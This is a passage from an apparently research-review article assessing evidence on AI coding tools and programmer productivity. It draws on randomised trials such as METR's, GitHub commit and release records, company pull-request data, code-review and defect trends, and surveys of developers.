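There is little evidence that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown, though critics of the trial have often blamed it because only 44 per cent of the programmers had used the tool before. Those who had used it were slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. The maintainer, who was new to agents, also doubted that inexperience mattered much. Much longer practice might still have helped. Becker and colleagues also checked for cheating, which they found in 3 of 54 recordings, and tried other ways of measuring time and estimating the effect, but the slowdown remained.

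The result is good evidence about experts using early-2025 tools on large projects they know well. It doesn't contradict the Copilot trials, because a freelancer writing a small server from scratch is in nearly the opposite position. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models could soon speed up even these programmers.

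### Perceived and measured speed

The trial's most lasting result may be the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured. They were experienced and were judging their own work soon after doing it, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody observes directly because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

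People can also underestimate the speed-up. In the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues, participants guessed that the tool raised productivity by 35 per cent. That would have cut the time by about a quarter, but the measured cut was more than half. Half of those asked had only watched a short video about Copilot, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to apply a standard discount to what programmers report.

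The programmers in METR's trial may have misjudged how AI affected their speed because they went partly by effort. Some said that working with AI was less tiring, and an hour of supervising may feel shorter than an hour of concentrated typing. METR could not confirm this explanation. Surveys of how much faster AI makes programmers, including one that METR ran in 2026, rely on the same kind of estimate that these programmers got wrong.

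### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread among open-source programmers. According to METR (2026), the trial covered more than 800 tasks and included 57 programmers, 10 from the original trial and 47 new ones. The design was much the same, but the new programmers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, and the pay was $50 an hour.

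Returning programmers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). New ones took 4 per cent less (interval: 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The change from 19 per cent longer to 18 per cent shorter may partly reflect who came back, since only 10 of the original 16 programmers did and they were not a random sample.

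METR itself considers these numbers unreliable, because by late 2025 many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. If programmers keep tasks out of a trial because AI would help with them, the trial will underestimate the time AI saves, even if the remaining tasks are assigned at random. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes four hours by hand. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference on the other six, so it cuts the total from 40 hours to 32, a saving of 20 per cent. If the programmer keeps two of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, to avoid doing them by hand, AI cuts the total for the remaining eight from 32 hours to 28, and the measured saving falls to 12.5 per cent. If the programmer withholds all four, the measured saving is zero.

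Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber, and one admitted to avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. Holding back such tasks leaves some of the largest gains out of the trial. Refusing to take part can do the same. If the people who gain the most from AI decline to do half their work without it, the trial measures only those who gain less.

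The lower pay probably made both problems worse. A programmer might put up with a slow afternoon of writing code by hand for $150 an hour, but could more easily refuse at $50. METR, however, thinks the main reason was that programmers had come to expect more from AI.

Some tasks also went unfinished after being randomly assigned. Certain programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones take less time on average, which makes AI look less useful.

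Task time is harder to measure when programmers run agents in parallel. A programmer may start an agent on one task and work on something else for forty minutes while it runs. Counting those forty minutes as time spent on the first task makes AI look slow. Leaving them out gives a more sensible figure, but the programmer then has to reconstruct how much attention each task received. Several programmers found this difficult, so the figure could be too high or too low.

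Most of these problems hide gains from AI, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and believes that programmers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It also calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The argument for a lower bound depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI helps with, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. If they held back tasks because they wrongly expected AI to help, the bias would be smaller. The data METR released modestly support the programmers' judgement. On tasks where they had expected AI to save at least an hour, the estimated time saving was about 12 per cent, against 5 per cent on the rest. This comparison is rough because the one-hour cut-off was chosen after trying several.

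Other features of the trial could make AI look better than it is. Some programmers told METR that they had switched to kinds of task that suit agents. A large gain in speed on such tasks may mean a smaller gain in value if the programmers would otherwise have chosen more useful work. Others said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI.

METR is considering several design changes, each with a drawback. Short, intensive and better-paid sessions would keep more people in the trial but cover less of their normal work. Fixed tasks would stop people from withholding any, but would lose the realism that set METR's trials apart. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or without AI would remove the choice of tasks, but even fewer people would volunteer, and differences between programmers would make the result less precise.

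### Code quality, maintenance and learning

A trial that measures only how long a task takes will overstate the gain from AI if the time saved comes from leaving code that is harder for the next person to work with. Borg and colleagues tested for this in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some of them added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 new people, who extended it without using AI or knowing who had written it.

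The new programmers took a median of 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on the code written with AI. Measures of code quality did not differ significantly either. There was therefore no sign that using AI made the code harder for others to work on, though the test could have missed a moderate effect. It covered a single handover of a small application, and the programmers who wrote the original code mostly used autocomplete and chat rather than leaving the whole job to an agent.

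*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied agents outside the laboratory, but without random assignment. It followed 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents and comparable human contributors for 90 days after merging. None of the agents' code needed more maintenance per line than human code, though a project that takes in twice as much code could still face twice the maintenance. Project teams reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, 1.3 times as often.

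AI assistance could also reduce how much programmers learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from an Anthropic research programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using a Python library that none of them knew. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

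The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time either. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes of a 35-minute session writing questions to it. The four who handed the whole task to it were the fastest, at about 20 minutes, and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

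*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with an agent. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small browser game, half with an agent that edited the code and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the game without the agent, their early lead mostly disappeared, even though their code was a better starting point.

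Both learning studies appeared in 2026 but used older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They also lasted only about an hour or two, so they can't show whether a programmer who works this way for years ends up less skilled or just skilled at other things. Even so, they suggest that some of the time saved on a first task can be lost on the next one.

In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. Trials of this kind all face this problem, which makes the two groups more alike and pulls the measured effect towards zero. The researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording before they could trust their comparison.

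### Work and effects that no trial reaches

A trial of speed needs tasks that people will do both with and without AI, which excludes work that nobody would attempt without it, such as building a tool needed for only one afternoon or writing a program in a language the programmer can't read. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 programmers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before, and 37 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach. For such work, the time without AI is effectively infinite, so the speed gain can't be meaningfully calculated. The gain in value can be, but that requires a judgement of what the result was worth, which a trial of speed doesn't measure.

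Trials also rely on one person's tools not affecting anyone else's output, which is often untrue in a team. Suppose half of a team gets an agent and starts sending twice as many pull requests, and the other half spends its mornings reviewing them. The first group's output would rise and the second group's would fall. Researchers would count the whole gap as the benefit of AI, although part of it comes from the extra reviewing. Microsoft assigned Copilot to whole teams for most of the programmers in its trial, which limits this problem within a team but not between teams that review or depend on each other's code.

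The difficulty is even greater for a market. A company that gives its programmers better tools before its rivals do may win customers from them, but that advantage disappears once every company has the same tools. Researchers can't give AI to one software industry and withhold it from an identical one, so to study the whole industry they need other evidence, such as the records of code and releases that Demirer, Musolff and Yang collected.

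## Records of code written and software released

GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, keeps a dated record of every commit, pull request and release. These records cover far more people than any trial, doing their ordinary work, and show what happens to code after someone has written it. But programmers choose whether to use AI, so researchers have to find a fair comparison afterwards.

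### GitHub's totals

GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote in early April 2026 that the site had received 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The two figures probably don't count the same thing, so commits are unlikely to have grown fourteenfold. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) gives 27.7 million commits in public projects alone for one week in autumn 2025, a rate of 1.4 billion a year. Williams's post on GitHub's blog, *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, gives nearly the same number as Daigle, but for pushes, which are uploads that can each contain several commits.

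Conffab compares the same measure, weekly commits to public projects, at two dates. These commits doubled in under six months, to 57.8 million in March 2026, and at that pace would grow about fivefold in a year. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a similar rise, sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion commits a month.

According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents started 17 per cent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 per cent in September. The September total was 110 million, about six times the number in March.

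Totals like these show how much people use AI, but they are a poor guide to how much useful software people make with it. Demirer and colleagues noticed early in their work that many projects, and even whole accounts, seemed to have been created only to try out a coding tool. They therefore studied only programmers who had been active on GitHub for at least eleven weeks before adopting one.

### Comparing adopters with the year before

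Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 programmers for up to 30 weeks after each adopted an AI tool. They dated adoption of GitHub Copilot from Microsoft's confidential subscription and usage records. For Claude Code, they used the first time a programmer saved a file named CLAUDE.md, which the tool reads for instructions. For OpenAI's Codex, which labels the branches it creates, they used the date of its first pull request.

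The study matched each adopter with a programmer who never adopted any of the tools and who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. That programmer had to have submitted a pull request on the same calendar date (or in the same week, for tools whose adoption dates came from Microsoft's records) and made about as many commits as the adopter over the previous eleven weeks. Without the pull request requirement, the study would have overstated the benefit, because people often start using a new tool just as they begin a burst of work.

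The one-year gap avoids a comparison with programmers who appeared not to use AI in 2025. By then many programmers were using AI privately without leaving any trace in public projects, so some apparent non-users might have been using it. Those who really did avoid AI might also have been less active or less keen. However, comparing across years means that anything else that made programmers busier in 2025 than in 2024 is counted as an effect of the tool.

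Twenty-one to thirty weeks after adoption, autocomplete had raised weekly commits by 36 per cent and synchronous agents by 109 per cent. Asynchronous agents added commits of their own equal to another 34 per cent. Demirer and colleagues add these up and round them to cumulative gains of 40, 140 and 180 per cent. The last two totals combine different groups of programmers, since the autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025.

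To check whether adopting any new tool would produce a similar rise, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no clear lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, was associated with a lasting rise of 23 per cent. Docker probably does help programmers, so 23 per cent probably overstates the bias. Subtracting all of it from the estimate for synchronous agents would still leave a gain of about 86 per cent.

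Demirer and colleagues also note that their autocomplete estimate is consistent with the randomised trials by Cui and colleagues. The trials counted pull requests, which rose by 26 per cent, with an interval from 6 to 46. In the matched comparison, pull requests rose by 11 per cent and commits by 36 per cent, and both estimates fall inside that interval. This is some reassurance about the method, but the interval is so wide that very different estimates would also fall inside it. There is no comparable trial for agents, where the estimates are much larger.

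Claude Code's adopters made 199 per cent more commits, while users of Copilot's synchronous agent made only 43 per cent more. The tools themselves may not explain all of this gap. Claude Code runs from a command line, so it may have attracted more skilled programmers who would have gained more from any agent.

### How much the average hides

The headline figures average each programmer's percentage change, which gives someone who rarely commits as much weight as someone who commits often. If one programmer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 50 to 65, the average gain is 115 per cent, but their combined commits rise only 33 per cent, from 51 to 68.

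With synchronous agents, the least active quarter of programmers, who averaged less than one commit a week, made 217 per cent more commits, while the most active quarter, who averaged about 21 a week, made 62 per cent more. Weighting each quarter by its number of commits lowers the overall gain from 109 per cent to about 70 per cent. Even that may be too high, because a separate estimate for the most active tenth gives a gain of only 12 per cent.

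*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, finds a far smaller effect. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 programmers. They estimated that AI was writing 29 per cent of such functions in the United States and that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. The estimate is lower partly because it averages the gain across all programmers, including those who hardly use AI, while Demirer and colleagues measured only adopters. The *Science* study also found that the gains went mainly to experienced programmers. This need not contradict the large gains among the least active, since an experienced programmer may work mostly on private projects and rarely commit to public ones.

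### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the same programmers' output at six points between writing code and releasing it. The gains from AI coding tools shrink at almost every step toward release.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
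| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The main exception is pull requests from asynchronous agents, which rose more than commits did. These agents open pull requests themselves, which adds directly to the count. They cannot publish a release, so the last row has no figure for them.

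AI tends to write longer code than people do, which could inflate the number of lines without adding anything useful. This explains the later rows less well, because a pull request counts once however long it is. If AI also led people to split their work into more commits and pull requests, those rows would be too high, and the real drop from code to commits would be larger than the rows show.

Of the six measures, releases are the closest to what customers receive, but the estimate for them is also the least reliable. Adopters of synchronous agents published 20 per cent more releases, while adopters of Docker, the comparison product, published 12 per cent more. The 8-point difference is within the margin of error. Docker is a packaging tool, so it may have caused some of the increase among its adopters. The result also varies by tool, from 29 per cent for Claude Code to almost nothing for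 Copilot's synchronous agent and Codex. Synchronous agents made no measurable difference among the tenth of programmers who already released the most.

The measure could also miss some benefits of AI. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues had to exclude anyone with no releases in the eleven weeks before adoption. That removed about five in six of the Claude Code adopters, including anyone whom AI helped to publish something for the first time. A team that releases on the first of every month would also show no change, even if each release contained twice as many improvements. The 30 per cent is therefore a rough estimate of the change in how often people release software, and doesn't measure how much each release contains.

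### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reading the code, testing it or deciding what belongs in a release. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is high, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers, but if it is below one, the shortage limits the result and extra code adds little.

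If the input from the previous stage grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, the output of the stage grows by a factor

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. The weight θ is the percentage by which output rises when incoming work rises by 1 per cent, starting from the situation before AI. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because σ stays the same whatever the amount of each input.

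Take a single stage where code and human effort have equal weight, so θ is 0.5, and let σ be 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With 2.8 times as much code:

- 2.8^(−3) is about 0.046.
- Half of 0.046 plus one half is about 0.523.
- 0.523^(−1/3) is about 1.24.

With 2.8 times as much code, output rises by 24 per cent. With unlimited code, the code term drops to zero and output rises to 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, times its original level. That is only two percentage points more, because at 2.8 times as much code, human effort is already almost the only limit on output.

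To find realistic values, Demirer and colleagues fitted the formula to the autocomplete results, since autocomplete affects only the first stage. The best fit was a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25. Starting from the measured 228 per cent rise in lines and applying the formula once for each of the five later stages gives gains of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 per cent. The measured gains were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 per cent.

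With these values, the model predicts that even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent, barely more than it predicts for autocomplete. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20 per cent, which is above the model's limit for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help directly with later stages, and that the bottleneck is moving towards release as AI takes on more of the work.

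The model's close fit is limited evidence for it, because the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. A fixed release schedule would also produce a similar drop at the last stage. The model assumes that people spend the same amount of time on each stage as before, but a programmer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing, so more of the gain would carry through to later stages. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the fitted values as suggestive. Human work would limit the gain even if those values were somewhat off, but any forecast of how large the gain could become depends on them.

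### More new apps but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users at all, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people download software.

| Marketplace | New applications a month, earlier | Most recent | Use of new applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April 2026) | Roughly flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after a long decline | About 60,000 (mid-2026) | Roughly flat |
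| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 (mid-2026) | Falling, as before |
| SourceForge | No clear change | No clear change | No increase |

"Use" here means the total ratings or downloads that a month's new applications collect in their first three months. This total should have grown with the number of applications if the extra ones had found users. But the share of new iPhone applications with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

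The extra applications may be worse. AI makes it easy to publish a working application, but finding out what people want and improving the application over several versions take as much effort as before. Lower development costs may also lead people to build applications that weren't worth building before.

The other explanation is that people can't find the new applications. People have no more time to spend on apps than before, and twice as many new ones compete for places in the same search rankings and recommendations, so even good applications would each get fewer users. Discovery also takes time, and the data cover barely a year of applications built with agents.

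Demirer and colleagues can't choose between these explanations, but they rule out a third, that people have switched to new applications that suit them better, which would be a benefit even if total use stayed flat. They rule it out because a growing share of applications have hardly any users. That seems too strong, because the number of applications that people use can rise even when their share falls. If the number of new iPhone applications doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 per cent, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third.

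These data also miss improvements to older applications. When a company adds a useful feature to software that millions of people already have, neither the number of new applications nor their use changes. Much professional programming is work of this kind. The marketplace data are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of popular new consumer apps, but they provide little evidence about whether existing software is improving faster.

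### Records from inside companies

Public records also leave out most business software. Using GitHub's internal data, Demirer and colleagues found that only 24 per cent of the people who used GitHub's asynchronous agent in November 2025 could be seen using it in public activity. The others used it only in private projects, and the best evidence about them comes from companies that let researchers see their records.

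*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at a medium-sized seller of business software and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools.

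It reached the target in the tenth month. The average programmer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that programmers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features, which are harder to pad than routine maintenance, also roughly doubled.

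AI may not have caused all of the doubling in output. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a person started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the old level with the amount of use typical of April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among both users and non-users. They therefore put AI's effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Stricter methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give smaller effects, some too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

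The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5 and 26 per cent, and light users gained nothing. This may be partly because people with more to build use the tools more. Programmers gained 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. METR's early 2025 trial, which found a slowdown, also studied mature projects.

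Other company records show gains of a similar size. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of people who used the code editor Cursor in 2025. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz on Cursor's own website, reports that companies merged 39 per cent more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. According to LeadDev, a trade publication, users asked the agent to write code in nearly two in three opening messages, while experienced programmers more often asked for explanations or plans. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) found that 16,223 Microsoft engineers produced about 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. That comparison could be misleading, because people use their tools more in busy weeks.

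It is less clear whether the growing gains come from better models or from more practice. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks and found that their gains levelled off, then rose sharply in late November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with use, but found no extra gain for AI users after that release or the next. However, their test compared users with the few people still working without AI, and it could not detect an improvement that reached everyone at once. Better models probably also led people to use the tools more. Demirer and colleagues cite a later study by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, which found that Cursor users sent 44 per cent more messages to the agent after new models arrived in late 2025.

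All these company studies count pull requests. None measures how much more software customers received or what it was worth to them, so they leave untested whether the gains in business software shrink sharply between pull requests and releases, as they do in public projects.

### What happened to review

At the company that ordered a doubling, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers.

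| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, the same share as before. A reviewer can read code carefully and still approve it without comment, but reviewers with twice as much to read are more likely to skim.

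Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than others of the same size by the same author. They did not need more rounds of correction, so He and colleagues suspect that they were waiting for reviewers to have time. For the slowest tenth of all pull requests, the time from first commit to merging peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more of them skipped careful review. Those that still received written comments remained slower than before the rise.

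In the weak-link model, a company that replaces human reviewers with AI stops relying on the scarce input. This removes the bottleneck only if the AI reviewers catch most of the faults that people would have caught. Otherwise, the company has postponed some of the work until the faults appear.

The trend is less clear in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests, and this rate has hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few very active people seem to account for it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was only about 50 per cent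 even before agents existed.

### Defects and maintenance

He and colleagues found a slight fall in the share of pull requests that undid a change already merged into the main code. That share should have risen if faster work and lighter review had let in many serious faults. Programmers were also no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

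This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but slower damage is still possible. A reversal requires someone to notice the fault and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. A count of reversals also misses outages, security holes and code that works but is hard to modify. Pull requests that fix faults grew 2.6-fold, faster than the 2.1-fold growth in those that add features. He and colleagues can't tell whether programmers were fixing old faults that they had never had time for or new ones that AI had introduced, because a count of pull requests doesn't distinguish between the two.

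Across 182 open-source projects, agents' code needed about as much maintenance overall as human code, but it needed bug fixes significantly more often and introduced more security weaknesses. Two studies cited by He and colleagues report related problems. Popescu and colleagues (2026) found that people rewrite agents' code more often, and Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the extra output leaves a shrinking group of experienced reviewers with more of the maintenance.

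*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (Agarwal, Kästner and Vasilescu, 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up a great deal at first, but the gain faded, while the code became more complex and stayed that way. Complex code takes longer to understand and change, so the early speedup may have made later work slower.

Demirer and colleagues found no such fading. The gains they measured from synchronous agents were larger after 21 to 30 weeks than after 11 to 20. But they followed people, who can leave a project that has become too complex and start another, while Agarwal and colleagues followed projects. The models had also improved since the Cursor study, which predates Claude Opus 4.5. If newer agents write code that is easier to maintain, or can handle the complexity, the gains may no longer fade. Testing this would require records of the same projects over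 several years, and coding agents have existed for less than two years.

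## Surveys of programmers and managers

Records of code show what programmers produced, but not what they would have produced without AI. Researchers can ask them in a survey. Surveys cost little and take weeks, so they can cover tools released only months earlier. They can also include people who refuse to join trials.

The weakness of these surveys is that respondents have to judge a difference they never observed, and the programmers in METR's first trial judged it wrongly. After a year with agents, a programmer may also have forgotten how long the same work used to take. METR notes that surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later.

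### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average but had used agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR mainly wanted to know the value gain, where "value" meant whatever the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. It asked about this in three ways:

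- **Months.** How many months would it have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- **Copies.** How many people with the same skills and knowledge, but no AI, would the team need to hire as a replacement?
- **Fraction.** What fraction of the value would the respondent have delivered without AI?

The median value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The median answer to a separate question about speed was 3 times. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years, and the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

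### Why the speed gain is larger

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends four of them using AI to build a dashboard that displays the project's data. Building it by hand would have taken 40 hours, and nobody would have paid for that. AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours of work.

Without AI, everything the researcher did that week would have taken 36 + 40 = 76 hours, so the speed gain is 76/40, or 1.9 times. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as six hours of the researcher's usual work, the week produced 36 + 6 = 42 hours' worth of value, so the value gain is 42/40, or 1.05 times.

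The speed gain also depends on which tasks the respondent has in mind. Without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and done 40 hours of usual work, none of which AI speeds up, so the speed gain for those tasks is 1. The researcher could therefore honestly report a speed gain of 1 or of 1.9. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's staff polls think of the tasks they now do with AI, which gives the higher figure.

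METR had expected a wider gap between speed and value. If an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI, the speed gain is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if AI helps with nothing else. The gap may have been smaller than expected because few respondents spend much time on such projects, or because many did not fully separate value from speed when they answered.

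### How far to trust the answers

Some of the questions should have produced consistent answers. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have delivered half the value without it. METR found a sizeable discrepancy between the two answers. It also expected the "copies" question to give larger numbers than the "months" question, because splitting one person's job among several is inefficient, but found no clear sign of this. The value measures were moderately correlated.

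METR also gave points for suspicious answers, such as claiming more experience with agents than with AI tools of any kind. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents because they had too many points. Only about a third had no suspicious answers. A stricter or looser cut-off changes most of the main results little, but it affects the median speed gain more.

These checks can catch careless answers but not a misjudgement that respondents share. Respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, which is close to the speed gain that programmers in METR's first trial wrongly believed they were getting at about that time. The two groups did different work, so 1.3 could still be right for the survey's respondents, but the similarity between the two figures doesn't confirm it.

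Atlassian, which sells software to programming teams, surveys programmers every year, so its comparison over time doesn't depend on memory. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68 per cent to 26 per cent in a year. But METR's respondents thought their gains had grown. Programmers may be spending more time checking AI's work, or they may have got used to the new pace and stopped counting it as time saved. A change in who answered could also explain part of the drop.

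METR looked closely at the seven respondents who gave a value gain of at least 10 times on two or more questions:

- Two had published some of the work, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains.
- Two described results that METR doubted agents could achieve.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was probably a gain in speed or quantity and not in value.
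- Two gave too little information to judge.

METR could not confirm any of the seven. This is a good reason to distrust reports of tenfold gains, but the median would be almost the same without these seven people.

METR also asked how much pay respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 per cent of salary. This is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence because a model estimated the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and employees have little reason to give up pay for a benefit that goes mostly to their employer.

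The sample is a more serious problem. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of those it emailed replied. People with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. Heavier users of AI reported larger value gains, while METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. The staff may have been more realistic because they knew about the trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. The medians for these 349 people could therefore be far from those for technical workers in general.

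METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools. It also wants to survey the same respondents again to compare their forecasts with what they later report.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

In a separate study, METR tried a method that relies less on memory. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 read a shortened version of each and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results without AI. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero.

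METR estimated the time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting every window in which the person had typed a message. This could overestimate the time, since a single short message counts as ten minutes, or underestimate it, since time spent reading the agent's code without typing isn't counted, even if it lasts half an hour.

Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with it gives a time-saving factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats each factor as a soft upper bound on that person's productivity gain, partly because GPT-5 probably overestimated the time without AI. When METR compared 34 of GPT-5's estimates with estimates by staff, GPT-5's were usually longer. GPT-5 tended to count a session as successful if the person left without complaining, and its estimates did not account for how well the staff knew their own specialities.

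The transcripts also include work that would not have been worth doing by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". For one staff member, these tasks made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time that a sample of eight pull requests would have taken without AI. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If someone spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings, they do 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an overall gain of 2.5 times. The true gain could exceed the bound if AI helps even more with tasks outside Claude Code, though METR thinks this unlikely for these seven people.

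The person with the largest time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Working on several tasks in parallel could raise productivity in a way that METR's trials didn't measure, because participants did one task at a time. But the extra tasks may be less valuable.

### Delivery, stability and trust

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people in the technology industry about how well their teams deliver software. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) says that 90 per cent of the nearly 5,000 respondents used AI at work and more than 80 per cent believed it had made them more productive. Compared with lighter users, heavier users of AI reported higher throughput, meaning that changes reach customers sooner and more often, but lower stability, meaning that more of those changes fail or need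 urgent repair. In the previous year's survey, heavier users reported both lower throughput and lower stability.

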